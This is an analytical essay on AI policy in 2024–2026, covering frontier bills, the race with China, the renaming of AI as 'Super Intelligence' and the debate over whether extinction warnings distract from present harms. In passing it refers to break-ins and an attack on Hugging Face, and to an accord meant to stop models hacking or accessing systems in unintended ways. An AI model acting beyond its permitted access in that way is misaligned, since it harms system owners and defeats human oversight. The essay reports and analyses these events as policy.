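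Sanders had drafted a bill to stop the construction of data centres by March, months before the break-ins became public, so they cannot explain his original position. The first finding in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. But according to Gizmodo, he would have lifted the moratorium only after Congress had also dealt with electricity prices, climate change and lost jobs. He has opposed concentrated corporate power for decades and calls the heads of AI companies oligarchs. The warnings probably explain why he wants to ban superintelligence in particular, but they probably explain much less of why he wants to restrain the industry.

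#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act may be the least dramatic of the bills and the one with the best prospects. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the shutdown bill. It grew out of a draft they published in June, before anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's reasons, which were protection from "catastrophic risk", clear rules for developers and American leadership in AI.

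The original bill, which was aimed at catastrophic risk, would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Technology companies have sought a single national standard for years, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this the House bill closest to that goal.

Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. If that requirement survives, auditors will have to check for a process that Good described as a conjecture in 1965. The Democrats will control both chambers from January, and in an exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Any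 law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### Laws against harms that already exist

Governments also passed laws against present harms in these years, and these were often stricter. The AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Employers and schools may not use it to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Public authorities and companies may not score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and nobody may build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The maximum fine for breaking these bans is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the rules on systemic risk.

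Some of these prohibitions were already in the 2021 draft, so they were not a response to ChatGPT or to the arguments about extinction that followed it. Critics had documented discrimination and surveillance for years, and the drafters could describe the forbidden conduct in precise terms because it already existed. The frontier laws in Europe, California and New York mostly require companies to assess and disclose, as one would expect when legislators are unsure what they are guarding against.

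Measures on present harms depend on politics as much as on evidence, as two American examples show. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work. The state later limited employers' freedom to fire people based solely on an AI system's decision. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected.

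The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original law. Their opposition is a more likely reason for the change than distraction by superintelligence.

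## The race with China and the renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence"

Many opponents of AI regulation believe, like the people who fear catastrophe, that AI will soon be immensely powerful. If such AI would cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it means more deaths and less wealth. If a hostile government might build it first, delay is also dangerous. So the same forecast can lead politicians to propose either a ban or a crash programme.

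### The case for going faster

Accelerationists start with economic growth. Income that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and at 4% it doubles in 18. Economists attribute much of the long-run growth in rich countries to new ideas, which come from a limited supply of researchers. Machines that could do research would remove that limit. One extra percentage point of growth a year would make people about a third richer after thirty years than they would otherwise be.

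The medical argument is more urgent. Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that slowing AI down will cost lives, and called the preventable deaths "a form of murder". He can point to real achievements such as AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Determining a single structure used to take months or years of laboratory work. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But new drugs still need years of human trials, and nobody knows how much AI can shorten them.

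The argument depends heavily on the size of the danger, as a calculation with some invented numbers shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million couldn't justify even a day's delay, which would lose about 16,000 lives to save an expected 8,000, but someone who puts it at 5% could accept a delay of years if the extra time really made AI safer. This calculation counts only people alive today, and both the medical benefit and the risk are conjectures.

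AlphaFold is also a specialised tool. A government could encourage more programs like it and still slow down the general-purpose models that worry people, so its success is only a weak argument for building AGI quickly.

The argument about rivals is harder to answer because it can persuade even someone who accepts that superintelligence is dangerous. If one country stops and another continues, the world still gets the dangerous machine, and the country that stopped loses influence over how people build and use it. An authoritarian government could use the machine for surveillance or conquest. Anthropic's founders applied similar reasoning to companies.

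### From an essay to executive orders

The most influential account of the race with China is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI to arrive in about 2027 and huge numbers of copies of it to take over AI research soon afterward, making a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought the country that controlled the resulting superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses because their technology was a generation ahead.

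He thought China could still win by stealing American models or by building power stations and data centres faster. He therefore wanted much stricter security at the laboratories and expected the US government to take charge of the work. He argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. He also wrote about what would happen once China's leaders woke up to AGI, which implies that they had not yet done so in 2024.

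In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign long-term contracts with AI and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give those companies' supplies its highest priority. The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. It named no Chinese programme with the same goal in its recommendation. Congress has not created the programme.

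Vance's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025 shows that the race doesn't depend on AGI. He treated AI as an ordinary, if very valuable, industry that countries compete over. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also said that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings.

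Both versions have influenced presidential orders. In January 2025 President Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). That November he launched the Genesis Mission, describing America as in a race for global technology dominance and comparing the effort to the Manhattan Project, though its aim is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, not to build AGI (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). In a December order he blamed "excessive State regulation" for holding American companies back (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

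Bareis and Katzenbach had described this way of arguing in 2022, in *Talking AI into Being*. They found that the national strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany have much the same structure. Each government recalls a proud national history of science, warns that other countries are moving fast, and presents AI as an inevitable upheaval. It then offers its own leadership as the answer. The futures they promise differ a great deal, with the Chinese government giving the state a larger role and the American one trusting companies. But all four use foreign competition to justify spending, and each country's spending then gives the others reason to worry.

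The study is based on official texts, which governments write partly to impress voters and investors. It can't show whether any government believed that AI was inevitable, or whether officials would have spent less if they had described it differently. But since all four governments wrote a strategy about competition, such a strategy is poor evidence that a rival has a particular plan.

### Is there a race, and could anyone win it?

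The argument for racing needs evidence for three claims: that China is trying to build AGI, that whoever builds it first will stay ahead, and that regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead.

Chinese companies compete with American ones, and some want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's goal. There is less evidence that the Chinese state wants it. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting AI into industry, public services and everyday products. A secret programme is possible, but that possibility isn't evidence of a race.

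The Manhattan Project shows how a country can misjudge its rival. American scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project went on.

The atomic bomb is also a poor precedent for a lasting lead. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. The gaps in AI have been much shorter. DeepSeek released R1, which came close to matching OpenAI's o1, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1.

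Aschenbrenner answers that an intelligence explosion would widen the gap. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that the explosion happens, that the rival's research does not speed up too, and that nobody steals the model. Anthropic reported in September that its own pace had not even doubled in a sustained way. The claim about a decisive lead is therefore conjecture. It depends on the same intelligence explosion as the forecasts of catastrophe, so someone who dismisses the explosion as science fiction can't use it to justify a race.

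Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. If he is right, American companies can take some extra time for testing without losing their lead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead for this purpose. If the lead is only a few months, a delay is riskier, but the advantage of being first is also likely to be brief unless progress suddenly speeds up.

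Of these claims, the one about regulation matters most to legislators. In the White House's June 2026 executive order, *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, Trump wrote that the United States leads partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Yet the country also led while Biden's reporting rules were in force, and its companies have more capital and better chips than anyone else's. China has required companies to submit many public chatbots for security assessment and registration since 2023, and DeepSeek caught up under those rules. Europe has stricter laws and few leading models, but it was already behind before the AI Act existed. Regulation may still have drawbacks, but these cases show that countries can regulate AI and still compete, and that a simple comparison between Europe and America proves little about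 regulation's effects.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has a better argument against state laws in particular. He told a House hearing in January 2026 that a patchwork of them favours big companies, which can afford to comply with them all (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). The White House later told Congress that conflicting state laws would undermine "our ability to lead in the global AI race" (FedScoop, *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*). This is a reason to have one set of rules, which could be strict or lenient. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

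Computing power probably matters more to a race than safety audits do, yet the administration has not acted as if it were in an all-out race for it. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Approving them may be sound policy for a long commercial rivalry, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest within a few years.

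### How "artificial" became "super"

On 19 September 2026 Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose a new name for AI. The options were Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that he had settled on "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake".

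In the same speech, Trump rejected international control of AI and promised that the United States would encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". Walker (2026) notes in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump compared warnings about AI to the climate "hoax". So he accepts forecasts that AI will be enormously powerful when they are forecasts of wealth or victory over China, but rejects them when they are forecasts of danger. He may have reasons for thinking that people can easily control such a powerful technology, but he didn't give the assembly any. His claim that AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution is as conjectural as the warnings he dismissed.

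On 29 September Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the wording. As far as the law permits, executive departments must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, and they "will not acknowledge" the old terms. They don't have to change earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The order first describes an American-led technological revolution and then the American origins of AI, much as Bareis and Katzenbach would have predicted.

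The newspaper attributes the change to public opinion. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump's remarks about "artificial" sounding fake fit that explanation. To announce that machines now surpass people, he would have needed a new definition as well as a new name.

The order applies the name "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law already counts as AI under 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* gives the central test as whether a machine working towards "human-defined objectives" can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual surroundings. Trump's January 2025 order used the same clause to define "artificial intelligence", so for now the two names mean the same thing.

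The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* reported that he would send it to Congress, but the wording quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows that it goes to the President first. Kratsios has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and which laws would need amending. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal appears to have become public by early December, though he could have met the deadline privately.

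That day, Trump complained on social media that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and announced that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* recounts that in October he had called people who used the old term "THE ENEMY!"

The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public and has no general power over how people speak. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could question companies about the wording of their filings, but a binding rule would probably need a cost-benefit analysis and could violate the constitutional right to free speech. The commission had announced no formal change by 29 November. Several conservatives also objected, and Bream continued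 to say "AI".

Federal agencies have complied with the renaming but changed little else. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes continue as before. The Marine Corps told its staff that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The Food and Drug Administration said that the change put no new obligations on companies that submit information to it.

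### An accord and a task force

On the day he signed the order, Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology leaders. Some of them signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists eight business signatories, including Amodei, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's Brockman, but other reports count six.

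Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team would check these controls, an independent auditor would assess them, and a committee of the company's board would oversee the results.

The promise about hacking addresses what happened to Hugging Face, so the president has asked companies to guard against part of what the warnings describe, even though he calls those warnings a hoax. But the accord is voluntary, and RedState's writer, a Trump supporter who worked in regulated industries for thirty years, points out that it contains no standards for an auditor to apply. Without them, two auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, each correct by their own criteria.

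The participants described safety as part of the race. Amodei told reporters that if companies worked with the President, "we can win safely", according to The Tribune. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said everyone had agreed that American leadership in AI was "the most important thing for national security". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that once officials define leadership this way, slowing down becomes the danger. This describes the effect on debate well, because if every delay is a threat to national security, supporters of a delay have to prove that it is safe without opponents having to prove that China would benefit.

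On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to produce a report, which would be due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

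The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's group. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, explains that the task force will coordinate investigations into misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and companies, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can deal with misuse by people much more easily than with a model that acts without orders, because there is someone to charge.

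### One name for a spam filter and a hypothetical machine

A spam filter fits the statutory definition of AI because it predicts whether a message is unwanted and decides where to put it, following an objective that people have defined. Under the executive branch's new terminology, it is therefore Super Intelligence. Researchers use almost the same word, "superintelligence", for a machine that nobody has built. The two terms differ in capital letters and a space, which listeners can't hear. Print doesn't always preserve the difference either, since MeriTalk used the spelling "superintelligence" when it reported Kratsios's remarks.

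| Sentence | If it means AI as defined in the order | If it means a machine that far exceeds people |
|---|---|---|
| "The government uses super intelligence." | True for years | False, as far as anyone knows |
| "Super intelligence may never exist." | False | A reasonable conjecture |
| "Congress should ban super intelligence." | Would outlaw spam filters | Close to what Sanders and Casar propose |
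| "Super intelligence has helped doctors." | True | False |

Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". A diplomat who wants a treaty only on machines that could overpower humanity can't tell from this whether the United States objects to that treaty or to a regulator for all AI. The rest of his speech suggests that he meant both, but governments have separate reasons to accept or refuse each.

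The confusion can make people too calm or too frightened. Someone who hears that super intelligence already sorts mail may conclude that the warnings about it were silly. Someone who has read warnings that superintelligence could cause human extinction may be alarmed by the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office. Nobody has measured either effect, and people may ignore the new name.

Courts are less likely to be confused, because they apply the definition in each law whatever the title. Existing state and federal laws on AI therefore mean what they meant before September, and the bill to ban superintelligence has its own definition. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects the trouble to come from two vocabularies, as companies receive federal papers about "SI" while their contracts and state laws still refer to "AI". The law firm article on Mondaq adds that the two terms could come to have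 different legal meanings if Congress adopts a new federal definition and the states don't.

A new definition would be hard to write. It is supposed to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. If Congress kept it as broad as the present definition of AI, one law could ban artificial superintelligence while others funded research into "super intelligence". If Congress limited it to the most capable systems, it would need a test to identify them, which would raise the same difficulties as compute thresholds. Agencies would also need another term for simpler systems such as spam filters, because they have been told not to acknowledge the term "AI".

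The legal definition also fits the machine that MIRI fears less neatly than it fits the filter, because it refers to objectives that people have defined, and MIRI worries about a system that pursues objectives nobody chose. A court would probably still apply the definition to a superintelligence, since the test is what a system can do for a given objective, and a superintelligence could presumably carry out a task people set for it, such as filtering email. But the definition doesn't distinguish between systems that stay within their objectives and systems that don't.

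In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, The Steady State and Cash (2026) worry that the new language raises AI above the people who should govern it, and that Trump wants to be its sole guardian. The Force's direct line to the President gives some support to the second worry. The order doesn't fit the first, because in it Trump wrote that AI systems "amplify human ingenuity", which describes a tool.

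An SEC rule would bring the problem into company filings. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. If the company had to call its current chatbots "Super Intelligence", investors could think the warning was about products already on sale, or that those products were already as advanced as the AI it describes. Securities law is supposed to prevent such misunderstandings.

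## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critical AI scholars argue that attention and money are limited, so a government that worries about a future machine has less of both for people whom existing software already hurts. This objection doesn't depend on forecasts of extinction being wrong. Experts raised it before ChatGPT existed, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. In 2023 the journal Nature put it in a headline, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

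### The critics' case

Some researchers whose work was cited in the pause letter of March 2023 disagreed with it, and within days they replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the growing power of a few companies (DAIR, 2023). Margaret Mitchell, whose work the letter had cited, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Those harmed include migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering what chatbots produce. The researchers wanted these people to have a say, and wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

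They also argued that people who think of software as a "powerful digital mind" may hold it responsible for what it does and forget the company that built and sold it. O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that executives who warn of catastrophe can then present themselves as humanity's guardians.

O'Sullivan gives a reason to doubt the usual reply that governments can worry about both extinction and present harms. He blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than any documented harm from AI. Someone who ranks problems this way will always put extinction first, however certain it is that a warehouse worker is being hurt. Yet the worker's problem is much easier to solve,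 since money spent on superintelligence may achieve nothing, while legislators already know how to limit surveillance at work or require audits for bias.

The argument that talk of extinction could crowd out attention to present harms is strong, but O'Sullivan offers examples rather than measurements to show that it has. He writes that psychological harms from AI get "a fraction of the attention and resources" that go to preventing a hypothetical catastrophe, but gives no figures. Before 2023, when few politicians had heard of superintelligence, governments also did little about the monitoring of warehouse staff. Employers have more lobbyists than warehouse workers do, which may explain the neglect in both periods.

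### Four claims to test

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument in two steps. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies keep those debates focused on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms.

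They find little support for either step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Even if the four effects are real, they distract from present harms only if more attention to one risk means less for another.

Some of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues cite is out of date. They point to Governor Newsom's veto of a California bill on catastrophic risk, but he signed a milder one a year later. They also say there is no evidence that talk of extinction has increased investment. That is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly out of fear of what others might build. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that DAIR attacked. Swoboda and colleagues show that the critics haven't proved their case, but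 they accept that some distraction is possible.

The four effects are ways that talk of extinction might distract from present harms. To find out whether it has, one has to look at what would be diverted from those harms.

| What talk of extinction is said to reduce | What would show it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern about present harms | People who read about extinction worry less about bias or lost jobs | Fails for brief exposure |
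| Press coverage of present harms | Coverage of them falls when coverage of extinction rises | Large displacement unlikely up to October 2024; untested since |
| Money for work on present harms | Funders move grants from one to the other | Untested, though early figures show no cuts |
| Legislators' time for present harms | Bills on them stall because legislators are busy with advanced AI | Untested; the cruder claim that legislators ignore present harms fails |

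### What people worry about

Public concern is the easiest of the four to test by experiment. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, and nobody took part in more than one.

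One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

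The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value, adjusted here for the number of tests, is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

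| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

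Only one of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance, and it is an increase. The second study best fits the critics' claim: people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points. That fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's unadjusted p-value is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely. However, the third study wasn't an exact repeat, because half the participants in the second were British.

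In the third study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. The article's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes reasonably claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Arvind Narayanan, who opposes basing policy on extinction probabilities, responded to the article by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind over a year earlier.

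The experiments don't show what happens in a ministry or a foundation. A minister with time for one bill has to choose between harms, while participants could rate every harm ten out of ten. Officials may also hear the same warning for years from advisers and lobbyists, rather than reading five headlines once. And an office can change its priorities by hiring different experts, without anyone in it changing their mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, also treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle questions about agenda-setting, funding or regulatory attention.

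### Warnings that don't mobilise

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has produced no sustained mobilisation, which suggests that it has not captured the public's attention. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and believe the danger is real. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

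They also tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They suggest existential risk ranked last because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Indifference to extinction is a less likely explanation, because participants from the United States and China in the studies for *Beliefs about the end of humanity* considered preventing extinction a priority for society.

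The explanations are plausible, but they have to account for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did change public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the break-ins of summer 2026 may also have made the dangers described in warnings about AI easier to imagine, but their test was done before the break-ins.

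A British trial in March 2026 gave a similar result. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reports that the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different harms from AI. On the group's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The post also compares the roughly 300 people at the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI, in London, with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

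The polling is less clear. According to the post, the Seismic Foundation found that worry about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the same foundation, say such worry has held steady at around 60% in various polls.

Extinction warnings can persuade a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee's estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The 89 people whose answers could be compared had chosen to attend, and the study measured their beliefs but not whether they acted on them. Nate Soares of MIRI was a co-author.

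Talk of extinction could still distract politicians, even if it doesn't distract voters. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. According to the forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The message that came last with the public evidently worked on at least some legislators.

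Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with concerns about jobs and children, to create demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. Critics had accused such campaigners of using imaginary harms to distract from real ones. This plan would draw attention to real harms, but as a way to win support for measures against hypothetical ones. DAIR's researchers might reasonably ask how much the resulting law would do for the workers shown in the campaign's advertisements.

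### Newspapers, foundations and researchers

Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk appeared in about 7% of articles on AI's negative effects up to October 2024. Even if each of those articles had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen, and some of the articles on existential risk probably mentioned both. This is a rough limit on how much press coverage extinction could have displaced, but it doesn't account for the articles' influence. A proper test would follow the same newspapers week by week and check whether articles about discrimination became rarer after the extinction statement of May 2023 or Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

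The early evidence on funding, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on, comes from Grunewald's 2023 review of grants to groups that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address present harms from AI.

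Grunewald also found that Google searches for most critics of the industry and their organisations had held steady or risen. He estimated with a simple statistical model that interest in extinction had little effect on most of these searches. It did appear to reduce interest in copyright, though that is a broad subject mostly unrelated to AI. He called the evidence weak because the model left out other possible causes. Grunewald worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the people who fear extinction.

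These figures contradict a prediction that funders would abandon critics of the industry within months, but they don't show that the critics lost nothing. Ford may have planned its August grants before the letters appeared, and it might have given more if the letters had not been published. Funding for all AI-related work grew after ChatGPT's release, so a group's grants could rise while its share of the total fell.

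The largest known gift on the other side, Vitalik Buterin's tokens for the Future of Life Institute, was worth, on paper, more than three times the foundations' pledge. But he gave it in 2021, and nothing suggests that he would otherwise have given it to the Algorithmic Justice League. Testing the claim about money would require tracing the same foundations' AI grants from about 2020 to 2026 and finding out which proposals they turned down.

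Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety published up to July 2025. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", meaning attempts to discredit the other side. They describe the two fields as struggling over scarce attention and funding, but they did not study budgets. Most of the researchers seem to ignore one another, which could be true whether or not they compete for money.

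Some present harms may go unstudied for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers and companies overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills through relying on it, partly because of regulation, companies' economic interests and how easy a harm is to identify. Discrimination and hate speech, it says, get attention because laws already cover them. Nobody has tested these explanations either, but anyone who argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has to rule them out.

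### Legislators' time

Legislators have not ignored present harms since 2023. The EU has banned several existing uses of AI, and California has passed a law on companion chatbots as well as its law on frontier models. O'Sullivan makes the better argument that governments save their firmest rules for future systems. He cites Biden's executive order, which mentioned discrimination and labour but put its strongest duties on developers of the largest models. He overstates those duties, since companies only had to report their plans and test results. The EU also doesn't fit his argument, because its heaviest fines are for the existing uses it has banned.

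Grunewald found some evidence for the critics' view in the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That was a reasonable division of labour if those bodies then dealt with those harms.

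The closest thing to a documented case of crowding out came in 2025, when the British government removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit but kept advanced AI. The government was turning towards national security at the time, so talk of extinction may not have been the cause. Some British legislators had already accepted the critics' argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

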